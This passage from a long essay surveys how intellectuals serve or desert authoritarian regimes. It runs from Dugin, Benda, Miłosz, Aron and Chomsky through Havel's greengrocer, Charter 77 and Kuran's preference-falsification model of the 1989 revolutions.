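Dugin's career does not look like that of a chief adviser either. In 2007, *Russia in Global Affairs* placed him among thinkers who could not count on state support. In 2014 he lost his chair at Moscow State University after calling for the killing of Ukrainians, and he complained that Putin had not sent the army into eastern Ukraine openly. The authorities have treated him better since the 2022 invasion, and in 2023 a state university in Moscow put him in charge of a new school named after Ilyin. Putin's policy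 seems more likely to have moved towards Dugin's views for other reasons than because of his influence.

In 2023 the Financial Times reported that an oligarch had asked Sergei Lavrov, the foreign minister, how such a small circle could have planned the war. Lavrov supposedly replied that Putin had three advisers: Ivan the Terrible, Peter the Great and Catherine the Great. The story is second-hand, but it fits a ruler who writes his own historical essays.

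### Whether the regime has an ideology

Scholars who deny that Putin has an ideology usually compare his ideas with Soviet ideology. Evans defines an ideology as comprehensive and coherent, and finds that Putin had nothing comparable to Marxism-Leninism, which offered answers about everything from physics to personal ethics. But he also thinks Putin's speeches expressed a consistent view of the world as a harsh competition in which Russia must be strong and united. He reads Surkov's concept as a summary of what Putin had already said.

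Marlene Laruelle (2025) argues in *Ideology and Meaning-Making under the Putin Regime* that the regime does have an ideology, but a flexible one that draws on several bodies of thought and has hardened over time. Maria Snegovaya, Michael Kimmage and Jade McGlynn (2023) go further in *The Ideology of Putinism*, finding the same few ideas throughout Putin's rule, including a strong state and a special Russian destiny in opposition to the West.

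These writers disagree less than they seem to, because Petrov's manipulators could well have reused the same themes for twenty years. It is more informative to compare what Putin has lost over each theme. He lost nothing over sovereign democracy, but he has kept to the claim that Ukraine belongs with Russia despite heavy losses of money, trade and soldiers. This suggests that he has at least one conviction, though it did not come from a technologist.

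Turkey under the Justice and Development Party (AKP), in power since 2002, shows a similar mixture. Gürpınar (2023), in *Apparatchiks and Ideologues in Islamist Turkey*, studies the intellectuals who defend the party and calls their work political technology. They come from liberal, left-wing and Islamist backgrounds, and fit their arguments to different audiences. In the party's early years, liberals assured secular Turks that fears of an Islamic state were mere prejudice. Later, as President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan became more authoritarian, the party's defenders relied more on populism, nationalism and Islam. Yet Gürpınar thinks the party has an Islamist core and needs displays of piety, even fake ones, such as celebrities hiding their wine glasses for photographs. He treats the intellectuals' arguments as serving a function for the regime, not as their real opinions. This is a reasonable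 way to study how the arguments serve the regime, but it cannot show that the intellectuals are insincere.

Russian technologists could be open about how little they believed. The Soviet official Anatoly Chernyaev had nearly lost his party membership over a definition, whereas Surkov could tell a room of philosophers that he did not much care about his own term. The Soviet party's right to rule depended on its theory, but Putin's depends more on elections, however managed, and on his personal standing. His staff can therefore replace a formula without putting his authority in question.

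Officials can still revise the textbooks quickly when someone powerful objects. In 2023 Chechen leaders complained that Medinsky's book accused the peoples Stalin had deported, including the Chechens, of collaborating with the Germans. Medinsky agreed to change the passage, and schools received a corrected edition the next year. The doctrine on Ukraine will be much harder to revise. Since 2020 the constitution has forbidden giving up any territory, and in October 2022 Russia wrote four more Ukrainian regions into it. A successor who wanted to return them would have to amend or bypass the constitution as well as revise the textbooks.

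## Critics of intellectuals who serve power, from Benda onward

The Russian philosophers who questioned Surkov in 2007 mostly complained about his reasoning. Other critics have made a graver charge, that intellectuals who serve power betray their calling. Many have borrowed it from *La Trahison des clercs*, a 1927 book by the French essayist Julien Benda. The critics disagree about the motive. Some blame fear or ambition, while others think these intellectuals believe what they write or hope to influence the ruler. A theorist's motive affects how likely he is to improve a ruler's aims, because a frightened one will keep his objections to himself, but one who wants influence may at least try to use it.

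### Benda's charge

In *The Great Betrayal*, Benda (1928) divided people into laymen, who pursue material interests, and clercs, such as priests, scholars and artists, whose calling is truth and justice rather than practical advantage. Benda thought clercs could take part in public life. He admired Émile Zola for defending Alfred Dreyfus, the Jewish officer whom a French court martial wrongly convicted of treason in 1894, because Zola had acted for the sake of justice. He thought a clerc became a traitor by entering politics to help a nation, class or race win.

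Benda's argument starts with laymen. In earlier centuries, he said, people hated and fought without a theory about it. Cheap daily newspapers had since spread national, class and racial passions to almost everyone, and each passion had acquired "a whole network of strongly woven doctrines". German nationalists, French monarchists and Marxists all claimed that science and the laws of history were on their side. Benda called this "the intellectual organization of political hatreds" and thought it redoubled their strength. In his account, the doctrines entrenched these hatreds, because people who believe that history requires their hatred have little reason to give it up.

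In *La Trahison des clercs* (1927), Julien Benda argued that intellectuals, whom he called clercs, had failed for two thousand years to stop laymen from killing each other but had kept them from admiring themselves for it. In the late nineteenth century, intellectuals such as the nationalist novelist Maurice Barrès began to teach that each nation had its own truth and justice, and that people should think their country right even when it was wrong. Machiavelli had advised princes to do evil when they had to but still called it evil, whereas the new theorists held that whatever strengthens the state is good for that reason. Carl Schmitt's defence of Hitler's killings of June 1934 fits this description closely.

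Benda's main explanation was ambition. Barrès had begun as a sceptic, and his career flourished once he became the champion of "necessary prejudices". Anxious middle-class readers wanted books that defended order, and they dropped writers who didn't provide them. Benda also blamed vanity, because harsh doctrines let a writer strike a haughty pose. Another cause he gave was boredom, and he quoted a young thinker who asked in 1913, "Why not a war? It will be amusing."

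The history is the weakest part of Benda's argument. He took the motto for his chapter on the betrayal from Bossuet, who had praised Louis XIV for ending the toleration of Protestants. Sibthorpe and Manwaring were not unusual among court preachers, and medieval Christians who massacred Jews had plenty of theology to draw on. Benda replied in advance that he was comparing whole groups, so individual exceptions could not refute him, but he never tried to count them. He also wrote that "the Germanic world in modern times" had shown itself incapable of civilization, which is the kind of national generalization he condemned in others.

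Benda's test of a true clerc was that laymen immediately revile him. But laymen also revile cranks, and anyone can find somebody who reviles him. This may be why so many opposing camps have been able to use the charge of betrayal. Mark Lilla, an American historian of ideas, points out in Tablet that communists used it against fascists and liberals used it against communists, before others used it against the liberals. More recently, according to *Scribes without a Torah* in the Jewish Review of Books, the historian Anne Applebaum applied it to conservative thinkers who backed Donald Trump, and the left-wing journalist Chris Hedges applied it to a writers' organization that had failed to support Julian Assange.

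### Nizan's reply

Paul Nizan, a young communist who had studied philosophy alongside Jean-Paul Sartre, made the opposite criticism in *The Watchdogs* (1932). He argued that a philosopher who lectures on Justice and Spirit but never mentions unemployment or French rule in Indochina is not neutral, because his students learn that the serious problems are ones nobody has to act on, which leaves those who profit from the existing order undisturbed. Nizan objected to philosophers who claimed to speak about human life but left most of it out. The blog post *Paul Nizan watching the watchdogs* (2012) notes that he exempted technical work such as the philosophy of science.

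Nizan's explanation was class. He argued that philosophers came from comfortable families or drew comfortable salaries, and believed what suited people like themselves. He had a point about Benda, who lived on an inheritance before the First World War. Few people could have afforded to be clercs on Benda's terms, because he did not think a clerc should even take a salary from the state, according to Pascal Engel's sympathetic study *Benda ou la distance engagée* (2018).

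But if silence counts as service, a philosopher can prove his innocence only by joining the right party, and Nizan did not show that lectures on Kant had ever helped anyone stay in power. He also expected philosophers to change sides because he had given them reasons to, but if class determines what they think, arguing with them was of little use. In *Clercs et chiens de garde*, the Marxist philosopher Daniel Bensaïd says the idea of the committed intellectual rests on doubtful assumptions, including that such a person can freely choose his commitment by reason.

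Nizan left the Communist Party in 1939 over Stalin's pact with Hitler and died at the front the next year. After the war the communists accused him of spying for the government. They produced no proof when his friends challenged them, according to The New York Review of Books.

### Benda and the Rajk trial

In 1946 Benda wrote in a new preface that when the whole world kneels before an injustice that has become its master, the clerc must remain standing. Three years later Hungary's communist government tried László Rajk, its former foreign minister, as a spy for Yugoslavia and the United States. Rajk recited a confession that the police had prepared, and the government hanged him. Benda defended the trial, comparing Rajk to Esterhazy, the officer who had committed the treason for which the army convicted Dreyfus.

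According to Engel, Benda travelled to Budapest at about eighty and questioned non-communist Hungarian intellectuals, but he would not consider their arguments or depart from the party's line. Gratitude might explain this, because communists had saved him from arrest during the German occupation. He lived in Paris, so fear cannot explain it.

The historian Tony Judt thought Benda had changed his definition of a clerc's treason, from giving in to political passion before the war to following one's conscience against one's allies after it. Engel disagrees, because Benda never accepted Marxist theory and supported the communists only in practical politics. Benda had long kept theory and practical politics apart. He wrote that if the government had admitted that Dreyfus's conviction was unjust but upheld it for the sake of social order, he would have returned to his studies. He accepted that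 states could lie if they thought it necessary, so long as they did not call the lie true.

Even Engel concedes that Benda violated his own principle in the Rajk case, because he vouched for the verdict as true and also wanted it for the sake of the Hungarian regime. Benda's separation of truth from politics may have made this easier, since someone who has decided that governments will do what they must has less reason to check what a friendly government tells him. In March 1956 Hungary's party leader admitted that Rajk had been innocent.

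### Miłosz on the pill and the mask

Czesław Miłosz, a Polish poet, worked as a diplomat for Poland's communist government until he broke with it in 1951. In *The Captive Mind* (1953) he tried to explain why writers he knew had served it. The book's first image comes from a 1930 novel by Stanisław Ignacy Witkiewicz, in which an army from the East is about to overrun Europe and hawkers sell pills containing the philosophy of Murti-Bing. People who swallow one become serene, stop worrying about the meaning of life and no longer mind the army. After the conquest they work for the new order, but they cannot fully get rid of their old selves, and they go mad. Miłosz thought Marxist doctrine worked on intellectuals in a similar way. Many had felt useless and cut off from ordinary people, and the party offered them an audience and a place in history.

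People who did not accept the party's doctrine could practise what Miłosz called Ketman, professing the doctrine while hiding their real opinions. He took the word from Arthur de Gobineau, a nineteenth-century French diplomat, who described how dissenters in Persia hid their beliefs from the clergy and took pride in fooling them. In Eastern Europe, a scientist might recite the party's phrases at meetings to protect his research, or an official might praise everything Russian while despising the Russians. Keeping the secret gave such people some self-respect, which made it easier for them to go on obeying. Miłosz warned that after enough practice they could no longer tell their own opinions from the part they were playing.

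One of Miłosz's four portraits is of "Alpha", the novelist Jerzy Andrzejewski. Before the war Alpha was a Catholic writer with a reputation for moral seriousness, and under the German occupation young people in the Warsaw underground looked up to him. After the 1944 rising left the city in ruins and perhaps 200,000 people dead, he came to doubt the ethic of loyalty that had sent those young people to fight. In 1948 he published *Ashes and Diamonds*, a novel about an honourable old communist and the young nationalist who assassinates him. Party literary critics praised it and pressed him to go further. He publicly repudiated his earlier books and wrote what the party asked for. In Miłosz's view, Alpha wanted above all to speak as the conscience of a nation, and by then only the party could give him a national audience, so each concession seemed small if it let him keep his readers.

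This ambition is more interesting than the one Benda described, because Alpha wanted to do good and always thought of himself as a moralist. But Miłosz had served the same government, and had a motive for making the temptation look profound. Gustaw Herling-Grudziński, a Polish writer who had survived a Soviet labour camp, thought that fear and careerism explained more than philosophy did. The portrait also ends too soon to show that Andrzejewski left the party in 1957 and helped to found a committee in 1976 that defended persecuted workers. Václav Havel, the Czech dissident, later based a theory on the possibility that people can stop playing the part expected of them.

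### Aron's three myths

French intellectuals of the 1950s who defended the Soviet Union had nothing to fear from its police. Raymond Aron, a sociologist who had been a fellow student of Nizan and Sartre, explained their behaviour in *The Opium of the Intellectuals* (1955) by their belief in three myths:

- **The Left.** People imagine a single movement that has pursued the same ends since 1789. But free discussion, equality and state planning often conflict, and a party of the left may abolish the first in order to get the others.
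- **The Revolution.** People expect one violent break to achieve what reform cannot. Usually, Aron thought, it replaces one ruling group with another that has fewer limits on its power.
- **The Proletariat.** People give industrial workers the mission of saving humanity. A party then claims to act for them, and calls the workers free because it governs, even if it has taken away their unions.

In *The Opium of the Intellectuals* (1955), Raymond Aron criticised French intellectuals for believing in the myths of the Left, the Revolution and the proletariat. Someone who holds all three beliefs can condemn police violence in a French colony yet excuse a Soviet labour camp, because they think the camp is part of a history that will end well. Aron described this as a secular religion for people who had lost their traditional faith. He also thought that French writers resented having great prestige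 but almost no influence on policy.

Aron was surely right that many of them believed. But loss of faith is too common to explain it, since many people stopped going to church without becoming Stalinists. The philosopher Chantal Delsol takes the argument much further in Church Life Journal's *The Prestige of French Intellectuals*, an extract from a 2025 book. She holds that French intellectuals have been the heralds of autocracy in every era, because a centralized state shut them out of practical affairs and they learned their politics from books. Some of her evidence does not support this. She counts André Gide's 1936 visit to the Soviet Union among the shameful episodes, but Gide came home and published an attack on what he had seen. She also reports that a quarter of the students at France's most elite college belonged to the Communist Party after 1945, so three quarters did not.

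### Chomsky and the Vietnam experts

Aron ended his book by asking whether the age of ideology was over. The American sociologist Daniel Bell answered that in the West it was, and that experts could now settle each issue on its merits. In *The Responsibility of Intellectuals*, the linguist Noam Chomsky (1967) replied that the experts had an interest in this conclusion because it gave them power and prestige. He thought Western intellectuals were especially to blame for repeating official lies, since they had the freedom, training and leisure to expose them.

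One of Chomsky's examples was Walt Rostow, an economic historian who became President Johnson's national security adviser in 1966. Rostow had written that Stalin launched the guerrilla war in Indochina in 1946, and that North Vietnam began the war in the South in 1958. On this account, the United States was only helping a victim of aggression. Chomsky thought the first claim did not deserve a refutation. Against the second, he pointed out that, according to American government sources, North Vietnam planned its part in the war only after reports it received in 1959. He also noted that in December 1958 it had again proposed diplomatic and trade relations with the South. Rostow also based policy in Asia on the premise that Americans "feel menaced" by China, without arguing that China really threatened them.

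Irving Kristol, a writer who disliked the antiwar movement, had claimed that anyone with a good new idea about Vietnam would get a prompt and respectful hearing in Washington. Chomsky answered by quoting McGeorge Bundy, Rostow's predecessor, who had said that the serious argument concerned "tactics, not fundamentals". An expert could say that the bombing was not working, but if he said that the United States had no right to bomb, he was no longer treated as an expert and was counted among Bundy's "wild men in the wings". Xi Jinping's drafters seem to work within similar limits.

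Chomsky's account of the motive is less convincing. Rostow went on defending the war for the rest of his life, long after it could help his career, so he probably believed in it. Chomsky also chose some easy targets who reveal little about experts in general, such as David Rowe, a Yale professor who told Congress that the United States should buy up surplus Canadian and Australian wheat so that China would starve.

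The rule that intellectuals must always tell the truth has difficulties. A letter from April 1967, reprinted on chomsky.info (1967), asked whether Chomsky would condemn an official who lied to a reporter to protect secret talks on ending the war. Chomsky's record on other people's crimes is also open to question. In 1977 he and Edward Herman were very suspicious of refugees' reports of mass killing in Cambodia. He has defended this as criticism of the American press, but the refugees were telling the truth.

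### Philosophers and political tourists

In *The Reckless Mind* (2001), Lilla looked for the cause of intellectuals' attraction to tyrants in the thinkers themselves. His model was Plato, who sailed to Syracuse hoping to turn its young tyrant, Dionysius, into a philosopher, and left when he saw it was hopeless. Lilla argued that philosophers feel a passion for ideas that resembles love, and that those who cannot govern it are drawn to rulers who seem able to make the ideas real. A colleague is supposed to have compared Heidegger to Plato in 1934, asking whether he was back from Syracuse when he resumed teaching after his year as a Nazi rector.

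Lilla's explanation fits Heidegger better than Schmitt, since fear and rivalry account for much of what Schmitt did. Lilla also wrote about Michel Foucault and Jacques Derrida, who never worked for a tyrant. His explanation also does not predict who will go wrong. Karl Jaspers loved philosophy as much as his friend Heidegger did, and the Nazis removed him from his chair because he would not leave his Jewish wife.

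Paul Hollander, a sociologist who fled Hungary after the failed revolution of 1956, collected far more cases, first in *Political Pilgrims* (1981) and then in a 2016 book on intellectuals who admired dictators from Mussolini to Hugo Chávez. He argued that people who feel estranged from their own society look for a better one, and that their hosts use banquets, model factories and flattery to convince them they have found it. George Bernard Shaw visited the Soviet Union in 1931 and met Stalin. In March 1933, during a famine that killed millions, he signed a letter to a British newspaper dismissing reports of starvation.

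Hollander chose people because they had admired dictators, so his books cannot show how common such people were or whether estrangement caused their admiration. Bertrand Russell, for example, was a severe critic of British society but came back from Russia in 1920 disgusted with the Bolsheviks. The books do show that intelligent people will justify a dictator without pressure, since most of Hollander's subjects were in no danger and got little out of it except attention. But these admirers had no effect on the dictators' aims, and Stalin, for one, did not want Shaw's advice.

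### The defence of working from inside

Most of these critics say little about the best argument for serving a ruler, which is that somebody will advise him anyway and a decent adviser may prevent something worse. Alexandre Kojève, a philosopher who became a French trade negotiator, made a sharper version of this argument in 1950. He argued that a busy ruler can reasonably ignore a philosopher who describes the ideal state but cannot tell him what to do next. Thinkers who want their ideas to matter therefore have to go into the details of government, or rely on other people who will.

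Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on President Kennedy's staff, is an awkward case for this defence. In 1961 he wrote memoranda opposing the plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs, although Chomsky noted that Schlesinger objected mainly because the deception was unlikely to work. He lost the argument, and then gave the press a false account of the invasion. He later reproached himself for having said so little in the meetings that mattered. James Thomson, who resigned from the White House staff in 1966, called what holds such people back the "effectiveness trap". An official keeps quiet on one question so that colleagues will listen to him on a more important one later, and then keeps quiet on that one for the same reason. Thomson also wrote that the Johnson administration treated George Ball, its leading internal opponent of the war, as its official devil's advocate. This allowed Ball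 to feel that he had spoken up, and his colleagues to feel that they had listened to him.

Yet Clark Clifford, who became defence secretary in March 1968, helped to turn Johnson against sending many more troops. The Tet offensive had just discredited the optimists, and Johnson was in political trouble at home. Gorbachev's advisers got a similar chance after twenty years inside the apparatus. If they had all followed Benda's advice when Soviet tanks entered Prague in 1968, the party would have thrown them out.

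Frederick II of Prussia listened to a philosopher when he had little to lose by it. In 1740 Voltaire edited Frederick's book against Machiavelli for publication. Frederick came to the throne that year, almost immediately abolished torture for most crimes, and in December invaded Austrian Silesia on a thin legal pretext. Ideas he shared with Voltaire probably contributed to the torture reform, but they did not stop him from starting a war he wanted.

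Todorov quotes the literary historian Paul Bénichou's remark that the man of letters dreams of a society governed by an idea and "is never so miserable as when his dream is realized", though many advisers have seemed content. A more serious difficulty is that outsiders can seldom check what an adviser has achieved, because the meetings are secret and he tells the story himself. His defence is stronger when he can name a decision that changed and a point at which he would leave, though Thomson thought American officials were very bad at leaving.

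### The charge brought up to date

Nicolas Tenzer's late 2025 essay *Public Intellectuals At Dusk* applies the charge to Western writers who excuse Russia and China. He thinks intellectuals are no better or worse than other people, and he blames laziness, self-interest and a long-standing indifference to political violence. He proposes that they separate fact, interpretation and preference, and admit what their position implies. In his view, somebody who opposes all aid to Ukraine and wants an understanding with Russia may say so, but cannot also claim to care about human rights. His proposal is good advice, but the Ukraine example assumes that nobody who cares about human rights could hold this position, which his opponents deny. Some of them think that more weapons will only get more people killed, and they may be badly wrong about that without being indifferent to the victims.

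The critic Evgeny Morozov argues in The Ideas Letter's *The New Legislators of Silicon Valley* that some powerful people no longer need anyone to write for them. Earlier industrialists paid think tanks to defend their interests, but technology owners such as Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen produce their own doctrine in posts, podcasts and manifestos. Morozov calls them "oligarch-intellectuals" and compares them to Gramsci's "organic intellectuals", who come from a class and speak for it. In his account, they first present themselves as interpreters who only report where technology is bound to go, and then demand the laws and subsidies that would take it there.

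Morozov's examples show how closely the doctrine can match its author's financial interests. In January 2024, a few months after starting a drone company, the former head of Google, Eric Schmidt, published an article saying that Ukraine was losing the drone war. His stake is a reason to read the article carefully, though it does not make the article false. Morozov overstates how new this is. Andrew Carnegie defended great fortunes in an essay on wealth in 1889, and James VI, Stalin and Putin all wrote their own doctrine. Owning the means of publication as well is more novel. Musk bought Twitter, and Andreessen's firm invested in Substack, where many of his critics write.

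Morozov thinks technology owners met resistance from their own employees. He cites a 2023 study of political donations by 200,000 people in 18 industries, which found technology workers unusually hostile to the establishment and well to the left of their bosses. Staff at Google, Microsoft and Amazon protested against military and immigration contracts. The owners responded by attacking "wokeness", and Alex Karp, who runs the defence-software company Palantir, said in 2023 that people who did not want to be on the side of the West should not work there.

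Morozov predicts that men who silence their critics will lose touch with reality, as Soviet officials did. He thinks the Chinese party is shrewder because it collects complaints. He offers little evidence that these men have lost touch yet, and a business owner still has a warning that Brezhnev never had, because his business can lose money. But an owner who writes his own doctrine loses one chance to hear objections like those Archbishop Abbot made to Sibthorpe's sermon.

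## Intellectuals who withdrew their support

Some intellectuals stop serving a regime and publicly turn against it. The American sociologist Lyford Edwards thought that when a great many do this, a revolution is coming. In *The Natural History of Revolution* (1927) he called the change a "transfer of the allegiance of the intellectuals". The historian Crane Brinton took up the idea in *The Anatomy of Revolution* (1938) and renamed it "the desertion of the intellectuals".

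### What Brinton claimed

Brinton compared England before its Civil War, the American colonies before 1776, France before 1789 and Russia before 1917. He expected writers, teachers and preachers to grumble in any society, so he didn't count grumbling alone as desertion of the regime. Many writers in Victorian England were unhappy, including Thomas Carlyle and Matthew Arnold, but they broadly accepted the routines of daily life and didn't expect the government to change them. French writers before 1789 wanted to remake the whole country, and Brinton found hardly any active literary conservatives among them. He considered desertion by intellectuals in some respects the most reliable early sign of revolution. He found that ideas were always present before revolutions but didn't claim that they caused them.

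A revolution that broke out while the intellectuals were still loyal would count against Brinton's claim that their desertion leads to revolution, and so would a desertion that no revolution followed. Brinton was unlikely to find the second kind of case because he studied four countries that had revolutions. He also knew the outcome in each country when he decided whether its writers had deserted. Carlyle, for example, might be classed as a deserter if Victorian Britain had had a revolution.

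Desertion by intellectuals may often come before a revolution, but it doesn't mean that a government is about to fall. The English nonjurors gave up their church livings without bringing down William III. By about 1930, as the American journalist Chamberlin noted in *Soviet Russia*, many intellectuals who would once have opposed the tsar had become sceptical of the Soviet system as well, but it lasted another sixty years.

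### Sakharov and Solzhenitsyn

Andrei Sakharov had helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, so the leadership could not easily dismiss him as ignorant. In 1967 he wrote privately to the leadership, urging it to accept an American proposal to limit missile defences and asking permission to discuss the subject in the press. The leadership refused. In 1968 he let his essay *Reflections on Progress, Peaceful Coexistence and Intellectual Freedom* circulate in typescript, and the New York Times printed it that July.

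Sakharov argued that nuclear weapons had made the rivalry between capitalism and socialism suicidal, and that the two systems would have to cooperate and gradually become more alike. He considered intellectual freedom a practical necessity because citizens who cannot get information or argue about it have no good way to discover their leaders' mistakes. While still calling himself a socialist, he asked for a law protecting the press, an amnesty for political prisoners and the full truth about Stalin.

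Andrei Sakharov, who knew nuclear weapons better than the Soviet leaders did, wrote to them in favour of limiting missile defences, advice that might have improved their aims. They later barred him from secret work. The Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences in 1972, and his letter may have contributed, but the Americans and other Soviet scientists were pressing for the same thing. In January 1980, after he had criticized the invasion of Afghanistan, the authorities exiled him without trial to the closed city of Gorky. He stayed there until Gorbachev telephoned him in December 1986.

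The novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn addressed his short essay *Live Not by Lies* to ordinary citizens. It came out when the police arrested him in February 1974, a day before they deported him to West Germany. He argued that violence needs lies to cover it, so people who were too frightened to protest could at least refuse to repeat the lies. They should not sign or print anything they thought false, vote for a proposal they did not support, or sit through a meeting where nobody could speak freely. He admitted that some of them would lose their jobs. He thought the state would be unable to do anything to them if thousands of people did this, but he did not explain how the first few would survive until then.

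### Charter 77

In 1975 the communist governments signed the Helsinki Final Act, an agreement with the West that recognized Europe's post-war borders and contained promises about human rights. In October 1976 Czechoslovakia published two United Nations covenants on human rights in its official collection of laws. A group of writers and former politicians argued in a declaration, reproduced in RFE/RL's *Text of Charter 77*, that the state now had a duty to obey the published law. The declaration begins by citing the law's number and date, then compares the covenants with Czechoslovak practice. For example, the covenants promised freedom of expression, but the authorities kept people out of their professions because of their opinions.

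The signatories could challenge the government without refuting Marxism-Leninism or proposing a different system, because it could answer them only by denying facts that everyone knew or by going back on commitments it had signed. Even their covering letter to parliament, which the National Security Archive has published, cited the article of the constitution that let citizens submit proposals and complaints.

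The people discussing the draft included the playwright Václav Havel, the philosopher Jan Patočka and Jiří Hájek, who had been foreign minister in 1968. The novelist Pavel Kohout is said to have thought of the name, according to one of the first signatories in Radio Prague International's *Charter 77*. The number of first signatories is usually given as 242, although RFE/RL says "some 300". They included Catholics, former communists and rock musicians, and described themselves as a "loose, informal and open association", according to RRCHNM's *Manifesto of Charter 77*. *Socialism and Human Rights* records that three well-known dissenters had already asked the government in November 1975 to honour the Helsinki Accords. The Charter's demand was not new, but far more people had signed it, and they disagreed about almost everything else.

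On 6 January 1977 the police stopped Havel and two others on their way to deliver the Charter and confiscated the copies, but foreign newspapers already had the text. The National Security Archive's *Charter 77 After 30 Years* (2023) quotes the party newspaper's warning that anyone who tried to block "the train of history" with their body would lose their legs. Employers dismissed signatories, and universities turned away their children. Patočka, who was 69, died in March after long interrogations. In October 1979 a court sentenced Havel to four and a half years in prison for his work on a committee that defended the unjustly prosecuted.

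The regime also called the country's actors, singers and writers to the National Theatre in Prague to sign a declaration of loyalty, which people nicknamed the Anti-Charter. Thousands signed, and newspapers printed lists of their names. The government evidently cared more about their signatures than about what they believed, since it had never published the document they were condemning, and most of them could not have read it.

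### The greengrocer's sign

In *The Power of the Powerless*, Havel (1979) asked why a regime would want such gestures. He imagined a greengrocer who puts a sign in his window reading "Workers of the world, unite!" The man has never thought about how the workers might unite. His head office sent the sign with the vegetables, and he displays it because everyone does and because he could get into trouble if he didn't. Havel thought the greengrocer was really using the sign to tell his superiors, and any informers, that he was obedient and should be left in peace.

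The greengrocer would be ashamed to display the words "I am afraid and therefore unquestioningly obedient", even though they would be true, so the regime could not use such a sign. The official slogan lets him ask what is wrong with workers uniting, and so hide his fear from himself. The party leader can use the same doctrine to hide his wish to stay in power. Barker argued that rulers legitimate themselves mainly in their own eyes, and Havel's example applies the same point to shopkeepers.

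The sign also affects other people. Havel admitted that a woman passing the shop would notice whether it had tomatoes and would not read the slogan. But the same slogans hang in every street, and together they remind her what everyone else is doing and what the state expects of her. The greengrocer is therefore partly responsible for the pressure he feels himself. In *The Greengrocer's Kin*, Williams finds similar characters throughout Havel's work, men who seem powerless but share responsibility for an unjust system.

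In Havel's example, the greengrocer one day takes the sign down, stops voting in sham elections and says what he thinks at meetings. His superiors move him to the warehouse and cut his pay, he loses his holiday in Bulgaria, and his children may not get into university. Most of the people who punish him do so without conviction, to avoid coming under suspicion themselves. Havel thought the regime had to punish the greengrocer because he had shown everyone that a person could refuse.

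Havel overstated his case when he said that living within a lie can sustain the system only if everybody does it. The Czechoslovak government lasted almost thirteen years after Charter 77 appeared, and fewer than 2,000 people had signed it by then. Yurchak's work on the Soviet Union raises a different doubt, because if nobody takes a slogan as a statement of opinion, a greengrocer who displays it is hardly lying, and he may feel no strain that would one day make him stop. But whatever the greengrocer feels, people still judge a regime's support partly by what they see their neighbours doing, as Havel observed, and those neighbours may only be pretending to support it.

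### Kuran's model

In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) developed a theory to explain why revolutions that look inevitable afterwards surprise almost everyone at the time. In September 1977 a CIA study described Iran as an island of stability. The Shah fled sixteen months later. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately told associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive.

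Kuran's explanation was preference falsification, which means stating in public a view one does not hold in private, because of social or political pressure. In his model, a citizen sides openly with the opposition when

F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

x is the citizen's private preference, which runs from 0 for a wholehearted supporter of the government to 1 for a wholehearted opponent. S is the share of people he expects to side openly with the opposition. F(S) is the benefit to him of belonging to the opposition, such as comradeship and a good reputation among its members, and f(1 − S) is the benefit of belonging to the government's side. Each benefit grows with the size of its side. N is the satisfaction of being honest, which is greater the closer his public position is to his private one. Kuran left out any benefit from changing the regime, because one person can hardly affect whether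 it changes.

As S rises, the left-hand side grows and the right-hand side shrinks, so the citizen changes sides when the opposition reaches a certain size, which is his threshold. People who hate the government more have lower thresholds, other things being equal.

Suppose a society has ten people, and each person's threshold is the number of others who must be protesting before that person joins.

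| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at first | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Threshold after one change | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

At first Person 1 protests alone. Everyone else needs at least two protesters, so nobody joins. Then a policeman insults Person 2, and her threshold falls from two to one. She joins Person 1. That makes two protesters, which is enough for Person 3, and three is enough for Person 4. Each new protester brings in the next until all ten are protesting, although only Person 2's feelings about the government have changed.

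The average threshold fell only from 4.6 to 4.5, and no observer could have seen even that change, because people hide their thresholds. A society can also be much angrier than this one and stay quiet. If all ten people had a threshold of one, each would be willing to join the first protester, but nobody would go first. In *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*, an interview with Mounk, Kuran pointed out that the first person takes a huge risk because he cannot know whether there will be a second.

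In this model, an intellectual can be Person 1, the first to oppose the regime openly. He can also write something that makes other people dislike the regime more, which lowers their thresholds, or that convinces them that more people share their dislike than they thought. Kuran's full model also gives some people more weight than others. A lieutenant stationed in the capital, for example, has more weight than a peasant in a remote region, and a famous physicist presumably has more than most people.

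But the model is hard to test because nobody can measure thresholds in advance, and any outcome can be explained afterwards by assuming thresholds that fit it. The example also treats all protesters alike, although a friend's arrest or courage probably affects people more than a stranger's. Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, thinks important things were lost when commentators applied such theories to the Arab Spring and began to write of Twitter revolutions.

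### What the dissidents did in 1989

The events of autumn 1989 closely resembled the second row of the table. In Leipzig, East Germany, several thousand people marched on 25 September. About 70,000 came on 9 October, though the authorities had assembled armed police and troops, and nobody opened fire. The next Monday there were well over 100,000, and by the end of the month perhaps 300,000. In a survey the following spring, only 5 per cent of East Germans said they had expected a peaceful revolution a year earlier, while 76 per cent said it had taken them completely by surprise.

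Police in Prague beat student marchers on 17 November 1989. Petr Uhl, a Charter 77 signatory, passed on to Radio Free Europe a false report that one of them had died, which he believed, and the broadcasts brought many more people into the streets. On 19 November Václav Havel and others founded Civic Forum to negotiate with the government, and by the end of December he was president.

Fewer people would have marched if they had expected Soviet tanks. Soviet troops had put down uprisings in East Germany in 1953 and Hungary in 1956, and ended the Czechoslovak reforms of 1968. In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that every nation was free to choose its own system and he would withdraw 50,000 soldiers from Eastern Europe. In Kuran's model, he lowered almost everybody's threshold at once, which no writer could have done. Gorbachev's advisers, who had stayed inside the apparatus,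 may therefore have contributed more to the revolutions than the dissidents did.

Economic decline gave people a reason to want change and made the empire harder for Moscow to afford, but it does not explain the timing. East Germany and Czechoslovakia were among the richest countries in the bloc and Romania was one of the poorest, yet all three governments fell within about ten weeks. Dissidents were not necessary for a revolution, since Romania had hardly any who were organized. Its dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, used force, and more than a thousand people died, but the army changed sides and he fell anyway. Nor did having dissidents quickly lead to revolution in Czechoslovakia, where they had been active for almost thirteen years before the government fell.

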